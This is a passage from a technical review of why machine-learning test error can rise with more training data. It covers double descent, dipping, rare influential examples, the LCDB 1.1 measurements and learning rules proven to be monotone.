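The hypothesis also doesn't account for some peaks along the axis of training set size. The learning curve of a ridgeless Gaussian kernel can have peaks near n = D and n = D²/2, even though the kernel can fit any number of examples and so has infinite effective complexity. Likewise, a random feature model with N = 10D has a peak at n = D, though it can fit ten times that many examples. These peaks don't refute the hypothesis, which is about changing the training procedure at a fixed n, but they do show that being barely able to fit the data can't be the general cause of rising learning curves. The more general cause, as in the kernel theory, is that n is close to the number of features in a group the model learns readily.

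### How far kernel theory predicts wide networks

Training a whole network to zero error, with suitable initial weights and in the limit of infinite width, gives the same predictions as ridgeless regression with the neural tangent kernel. To test how well their formula predicts a real network, Canatar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units on inputs with 25 coordinates. The target was linear, and they used the calculated phase boundary to choose several levels of label noise. Kernel regression matched the formula very well. The network did too, up to a certain training set size, beyond which its error departed from the prediction.

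They attribute the failure to the network's finite width. With too many examples, the network no longer has enough parameters, and the random initial weights add variance that the infinite-width kernel doesn't have. But a network of this size has about 1.3 million weights, so simply counting parameters would put the threshold at about 1.3 million examples. A finite network can probably depart from the kernel with far fewer examples. As in the random feature model, it reproduces the kernel's functions only approximately, and this small error becomes visible once the kernel's own error is equally small.

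The test is also easy for the theory to pass, because the network is extremely wide for 25 inputs, the target is the simplest possible and the weights hardly need to move. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli and colleagues looked outside this regime by training five-layer networks to sort CIFAR-10 images, reduced to ten numbers each, into two classes. They controlled how far the weights moved during training by scaling the output. When the weights hardly moved, the averaged error of 20 networks became roughly flat once they were wide enough to fit the data, as the random feature theory predicts. When the weights moved more, the averaged error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. Fixed-feature theory does not explain that dip, which d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest is due to learned features.

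### Autoencoders and a network of transistors

Peaks also appear in some autoencoders, which are networks that learn, without labels, to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. In *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024) prove that the test error of a linear autoencoder never rises as the narrow layer gets wider. The theorem assumes enough examples to span the input space and compares models of different sizes, so it doesn't rule out a peak as n grows. In non-linear autoencoders, they report double descent along all three axes, including the number of training examples, and sometimes two peaks on one curve.

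The noise in these experiments was extreme. In one, 90 per cent of the training samples contained noise about 30 times as strong as the signal. When at most 20 per cent of the samples were noisy, the double descent with model size disappeared. The network has to reproduce its noisy input, so noise in the data acts as label noise.

In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025) built a learning system without a digital processor, using an electrical network of 32 transistor-based elements that each adjust their own conductance according to the voltages around them. They trained the network to separate points in a plane into two classes, using 1 to 64 examples with 7 per cent of the labels flipped. The test loss, averaged over up to hundreds of trials, peaked clearly at five examples.

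Five is far fewer than 32, so the number of elements doesn't predict where the peak falls. Simulated networks with only seven or eight trainable weights gave similar curves. Dillavou and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of inputs and to physical limits, since conductances can't be negative and can vary only within a limited range.

The share of misclassified test points had no peak in the same experiment. With five examples, the network often fit all of them by using very sharp boundaries, so its outputs on misclassified points were far from the correct values. These large errors add heavily to the test loss, which grows with the square of the error, but the misclassification rate counts every mistake equally. Whether more data makes the test results worse can therefore depend on the measure of error, and the theory in the earlier sections is about squared error.

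The peak also disappeared under the standard training method, whose correction signal shrinks with the error. When the signal is weak, small imperfections in the components stop the network from fitting the last few examples exactly, which in effect regularises the model.

### Does the peak depend on how one counts complexity?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent in trees, boosting and linear regression results from plotting two different ways of adding parameters on one horizontal axis. In the well-known plot for decision trees, for example, the number of parameters first grows because a single tree gets more leaves, and then, once that tree can't grow any further, because more trees are added and averaged. Each change on its own gives an ordinary error curve, and the peak appears where the plot switches from one to the other. Curth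 and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier or later.

Adding random features to linear regression likewise has different effects before and after N = n. Up to that point, each new feature adds a dimension that the model fits to the labels. Beyond it, the minimum-norm solution always fits n dimensions, and further features only improve the choice of those dimensions. Curth and colleagues varied the number of fitted dimensions and the number of surplus features separately, using 10,000 MNIST images. Test error followed a U-shaped curve as the number of fitted dimensions increased, and it fell as surplus features were added.

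They then propose an effective number of parameters as a better measure of complexity. Such a model's prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over test inputs. The double-descent curves for model size become U-shaped when test error is plotted against this number instead.

All of these experiments keep n fixed, but one can work out what the measure does when n grows. For ridgeless regression on Gaussian inputs with equal variances, the average sum of squared weights is exactly the quantity T(n) from the section on label noise. The effective number of parameters is therefore nT(n). In the regression with 1,000 weights, this gives:

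| Training examples | Effective parameters | Error from label noise (σ² = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.01 |
| 900 | 8,100 | 0.09 |
| 990 | 98,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,100 | 11,000 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.01 |

The error from label noise is σ² times the effective number of parameters, divided by n. The effective number of parameters rises and falls with the peak because it measures how much the noise is amplified. It is a useful description that requires no test labels, but it doesn't explain the peak away.

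The claim about counting therefore applies to model size, because the number of parameters is only a proxy for complexity and another proxy may be better. It has little bearing on the number of training examples, which isn't a proxy for anything. In this regression, going from 900 to 990 examples makes the test error five times as large with the same model and training method, however one measures the model's complexity. Curth and colleagues also did not study deep networks.

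### Large models in practice

Two of the same researchers, Jeffares and van der Schaar, have since argued in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that double descent, like some other heavily researched effects, seldom causes problems for people who build real systems. They point out that it generally doesn't appear in the large studies of how the performance of language models and vision transformers changes with scale. They attribute this to regularisation, both explicit and through early stopping and the randomness of training. They still consider the effect useful for testing general theories of deep learning.

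This is convincing for large, well-tuned models, and it agrees with the theory. A peak requires a model to fit the noise in its labels when it has barely enough features to do so. A language model that reads most of its training text only once or a few times doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't fit every word exactly. The absence of peaks in these studies is therefore not evidence against the mechanism. Likewise, the 2019 translation experiments are not evidence that the mechanism would affect a tuned system.

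The argument is weaker for models trained on small data sets. Fine-tuning continues training a large pretrained model on a limited number of examples for a new task, often repeating them several times. Some methods also train only a small fraction of the weights, which brings the number of trainable parameters closer to the number of examples. Studies of large-scale pretraining don't establish whether test error rises in these cases. A practitioner can check by training on half, three quarters and all of the data with the same settings and comparing the test errors.

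## Rising learning curves with other causes

If test error rises in such a check, the model isn't necessarily fitting noise near a threshold. Some learning curves rise and never come down. Others peak in a model with a single weight, when the training set has far more than one example.

### Dipping

A learning curve dips if the error reaches its minimum at some finite training set size, then rises and stays above that minimum however much data is added. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) gives two conditions for dipping: the model can't represent the best predictor, and training minimises a different loss from the one used in the test. The second condition is normal in classification, where the test measures the error rate (the share of cases misclassified) but training minimises a substitute such as squared error, because the error rate is hard to minimise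 directly.

A small example is a classifier with one input x and one weight w. It predicts the label +1 if wx is positive and −1 if wx is negative. In 90 per cent of cases x is 1 and the label is +1. In the other 10 per cent x is 100 and the label is −1. Both inputs are positive, so the classifier gives every case the same label. The best choice is +1, with an error rate of 0.1.

Training minimises the squared difference between wx and the label. A single example with x = 100 makes w negative unless more than 100 common examples outweigh it. With n ≤ 100 training examples, w is therefore positive only if all of them are common, which has probability 0.9ⁿ.

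| Training examples | Error rate | Bias | Variance | Squared error of wx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 918 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 603 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 356 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 6.2 |
| unlimited | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 |

(A wrong label misses the right one by 2, so the error rate is a quarter of the mean squared difference between the two. The table splits that quarter into bias and variance.)

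As the training set grows, the squared error, which training minimizes, keeps falling, but the error rate rises from 0.18 to 0.90. Bias causes this rise. The variance grows at first and then vanishes, because eventually every training set produces the same wrong classifier. A ridge penalty wouldn't help, because it shrinks w without changing its sign. Adding an intercept would help, because a line could then fit both kinds of example exactly.

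Loog and Viering describe a more general construction from the literature, in which every linear classifier trained on a convex substitute loss ends up with an error rate close to 1. They also count as dipping some cases of negative transfer, where more training data from one source makes a model worse on the data it is meant to be used on.

### Rare examples with a large influence

Using the same loss for training and testing rules out dipping but doesn't guarantee that test error falls as the training set grows. In *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) proved that adding one example can make ordinary error minimisation perform worse, at any training set size.

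In their simplest case, the label is always 1. The input is 0.1, except in one case out of 100,000, where it is 1. The model is again wx, without an intercept. The labels have no noise, but no weight fits both inputs, because the common one requires w = 10 and the rare one requires w = 1.

If the training set contains only common examples, training returns w = 10. This misses the rare label by 9, which contributes 81/100,000 to the test error. With probability of about n/100,000, the training set contains exactly one rare example. The weight is then lower, and the squared error on the common cases is 0.81/(1 + 0.01(n − 1))². For n far below 100,000, this gives

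test error ≈ (81 + 0.81n/(1 + 0.01(n − 1))²) / 100,000.

The error is 0.00082 at n = 1 and 0.00088 at n = 10. It peaks at 0.00101 at n = 99 and then falls back towards 0.00081. The model has only one weight, so the usual threshold would be at n = 1. If the common input is s instead of 0.1, the peak is at n = 1/s² − 1, so s = 0.01 moves it to 9,999 examples without any change to the model.

The chance of drawing the rare example grows in proportion to n, so the error falls only if the damage that example does shrinks faster than 1/n. Here the damage hardly shrinks until there are about 100 common examples, enough to outweigh the rare one. The error rises because of variance, which grows from 0.000008 at n = 1 to 0.0002 at the peak, while the bias stays close to 0.00081. A formula based on Gaussian inputs can't capture this variance, because it comes from whether the training set happens to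 include the rare example. The two-input case in which even the best ridge failed works in a similar way.

Loog and colleagues proved the same for the absolute loss and for the hinge loss, which is used to train support vector machines. They showed with a three-point example that the effect can still occur when the model has an intercept. They also found a distribution on which the error falls steadily without regularisation but not with a small ridge penalty.

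Regularisation can cause a rise when it happens to start the model at the right answer. Loog and Viering give the example of estimating the probability that a fair coin lands heads, starting from a uniform prior. Before any toss the estimate is 1/2, which is correct. After one toss it is 1/3 or 2/3, and the expected log loss rises from 0.69 to 0.75. The average estimate is still 1/2, so this rise comes from scatter too.

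### Peaks away from the interpolation threshold

*Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (Li and Sonthalia, 2023) presents two linear regressions whose test error peaks when there are clearly more examples than weights. Li and Sonthalia argue that earlier explanations don't seem to cover these peaks, but both look like the familiar variance peak.

In one of them, the label depends only on the input's position along a single direction. The labels are clean, but each of the d input coordinates has measurement noise of variance 1/d. With a ridge penalty of μ², the test error peaks at n = d(1 + μ²), which is 2,000 examples for d = 1,000 and μ = 1. Li and Sonthalia attribute this to how the ridge changes the alignment between the labels and the singular vectors of the data.

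The equal-eigenvalue model, in which noise does the most harm at α = 1 + λ, puts the peak in the same place. The regression has noise to fit because the model sees the relevant position only with an error of variance 1/d, and this acts as an unexpressible component. If the labels have mean square 1 and d is large, Li and Sonthalia's formula in fact simplifies to

test error ≈ 1/(d(1 − γ)),

where 1/(1 − γ) is the overfitting coefficient of the equal-eigenvalue model with λ = μ². In the example, the error rises from 0.00117 at n = 1,000 to 0.00121 at n = 2,000 and then falls towards 0.00100. Li and Sonthalia are right to reject the common belief that variance can only fall once n exceeds d. The size of the rise is modest, though, and the existing theory predicts it.

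Their other regression has noisy labels and no ridge penalty. A share π of the inputs are Gaussian in all directions, and the rest lie along one fixed line. Test error peaks at n = d/π, where the number of Gaussian inputs equals d. The model is at its threshold there for the directions perpendicular to the line, because only the Gaussian inputs carry information about them.

Pooling data from different sources can also make test error rise as the training set grows. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, studied linear random feature models with m features. The training set combines two sources whose inputs differ greatly in scale, as when two hospitals record the same measurements in different units. The labels are noise-free, and the true weights are the same for both sources.

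As the number of features m grows with the number of examples n fixed, the error has its usual peak at m = n and another at m = n₁, the number of examples from the source with the larger inputs. The smaller inputs hardly constrain the weights, so the model reaches a threshold for the larger ones first. If the variance of the smaller inputs is ε times that of the larger, the height of the extra peak grows as 1/√ε. In simulations with four sources of 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples, the error peaked at 50, 150, 350 and 600 features. The extra peak also appeared in two-source mixtures of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, with one part rescaled and the labels generated by a linear rule.

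These curves show model size on the horizontal axis. But the formula depends on m, n and the input dimension d only through their ratios, so it also implies peaks in the learning curve. If half the examples have the larger inputs and d is large enough, the learning curve of a model with 500 features should peak at n = 500 and again at n = 1,000.

Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob count all error that doesn't come from label noise as bias, so their peaks are in the bias. Averaging over training sets and random features puts the peak in the variance instead, at least if each source's inputs vary equally in all directions. As in plain linear regression, the learned weights are then a projection of the true weights onto a random subspace, which has m dimensions when n is above m. For true weights of length 1, the bias is (1 − m/d)² for every n above m, so the peak at n = 1,000 would be entirely variance.

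### How often measured curves misbehave

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) compiled *LCDB 1.1*, the largest collection of measured learning curves relevant to this question. They trained 28 standard learners on up to 265 datasets, nearly all tabular, with 25 repeats at each training set size. They counted a rise in the error rate only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs of sizes compared.

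On the 72 most carefully selected datasets, without rescaling the inputs, 11.1 per cent of the learning curves rose somewhere. In 7.1 per cent, the error at the largest training set was still significantly above an earlier value, which Yan and colleagues count as dipping, and 4.4 per cent had a peak. Their headline figure of 14 per cent also includes curves that keep falling but not at a steadily slowing rate. In an earlier version of the database, with a quarter as many training set sizes, only 5.1 per cent of the curves rose.

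Yan and colleagues note that in the worst case 5 per cent of curves could be false detections, so the overall share of peaks proves little. The differences between learners are much clearer:

| Learner | Rises somewhere | Peaks | Dips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43% | 38% | 1% |
| Ridge classifier | 18% | 14% | 4% |
| Small neural network | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 61% | 3% | 57% |
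| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18% | 3% | 19% |
| Random forest | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Gradient boosting | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The test for dipping involves fewer comparisons and is less strict, which is how dips can outnumber rises.)

Linear discriminant analysis and the ridge classifier account for about half of the peaks. Both are closely related to the Fisher discriminant, in which researchers first found the effect, and the discriminant analysis peaks lie near the point where n equals the number of inputs. Yan and colleagues didn't measure the variance, but the types of learner and the position of these peaks both fit the variance explanation. The two learners' true share is probably higher, because the curves begin at 16 examples and would miss peaks near that point in the roughly 15 per cent of datasets with fewer than 16 inputs.

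Rescaling every input to the range from 0 to 1 cut the ridge classifier's peaks from 14 to 1 per cent. This is probably because smaller inputs have smaller singular values, which makes the same ridge penalty relatively stronger.

The neural network's peaks arise because the software trains on small batches, and at some training set sizes the last batch contains only one or a few examples, which disrupts training. The peaks occurred at the same training set sizes on different datasets and disappeared when Yan and colleagues standardised the inputs.

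Gaussian naive Bayes meets both conditions for dipping. It assumes that the inputs are independent within each class, which is rarely true, and it maximises likelihood while the test measures the error rate. The reason the sigmoid kernel does so badly is unknown. Some of the dips might also recover with larger datasets.

In these measurements, a lasting rise is more common than a peak, but all learners used their default settings at every training set size. Viering and Loog recommend retuning learners for each training set, and nobody has yet repeated the measurements with tuning.

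### Learning rules that never get worse

A few simple methods improve steadily with more data, whatever its distribution. For example, the average of n measurements has an expected squared error that falls as 1/n. Another example is a classifier that divides the inputs into fixed cells and labels each cell by majority vote. Because its cells are fixed, this classifier isn't universally consistent, which would require its error rate to approach the lowest possible for every distribution. In 1996 Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured that no universally consistent classifier has an expected error rate that never rises as the training set grows.

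The cells have to get smaller as data accumulate, but dividing a cell can raise the error rate. Suppose 5 per cent of the cases in a cell have the label 1 and the rest have 0. A majority vote among three training examples has an error rate of 5.7 per cent. Now split the cell into two equal halves, with all the 1s in one half, where they make up 10 per cent of the cases. With three examples in each half, the error rate is 6.1 per cent, although there are twice as many examples in total. The best label is 0 in both halves, but in the half containing the 1s, the majority vote is 1 by chance in 2.8 per cent of training sets, compared with 0.7 per cent in the undivided cell.

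*A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (Pestov, 2021) disproved the conjecture with a classifier that splits a cell only when a separate batch of examples shows that the cell's labels are sufficiently mixed. In exchange for the guarantee, the classifier uses data inefficiently. It changes only at selected training set sizes, which are increasingly far apart, and ignores new data in between. At each update, the vote that determines the labels excludes the examples used to test the cells and those from earlier updates.

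*Monotone Learning* takes a more general approach. In it, Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) transform an existing classification method into a monotone one, with bounds on the error of the result. Bousquet and colleagues conclude that every learnable class of models has a monotone learner. ("Learnable" means that enough examples make the error close to the best in the class with high probability, whatever the distribution.)

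*Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) gives a more practical method, which keeps the old model until a new one is significantly better on validation data. This makes the curve monotone with high probability, but Loog and Viering note that learning may be slower. They also describe a later method by Mhammedi that needs no validation data and, according to its author, avoids the delay. These guarantees don't settle the case of regression with squared error, which has no upper limit. In 2022, Loog and Viering listed as an open question whether a consistent monotone learner exists for standard regression.

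They also asked whether maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, is monotone when the model's assumptions are correct. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves that it is for several standard models, including normal distributions with unknown covariance, whether or not the mean is known, and gamma distributions with unknown scale. Variants of the language model GPT-5.2 Pro produced the proofs, and Sellke and Yin checked them.

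Their main measure of error is the expected extra log loss from using the fitted distribution instead of the true one. For a normal distribution with known mean and unknown variance, this loss is infinite for one or two examples, 0.82 for three, 0.36 for four and 0.07 for ten. Each additional example helps less than the one before. The improvement depends on correct assumptions, because Loog and colleagues had shown that the same estimator can get worse with more data when the data are not normal.

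The theorem covers linear regression with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian label noise, even if the noise level is unknown. It is consistent with the peak at n = d because, with d inputs, the expected extra log loss is infinite up to n = d + 2, and the guaranteed improvement begins only after the peak.
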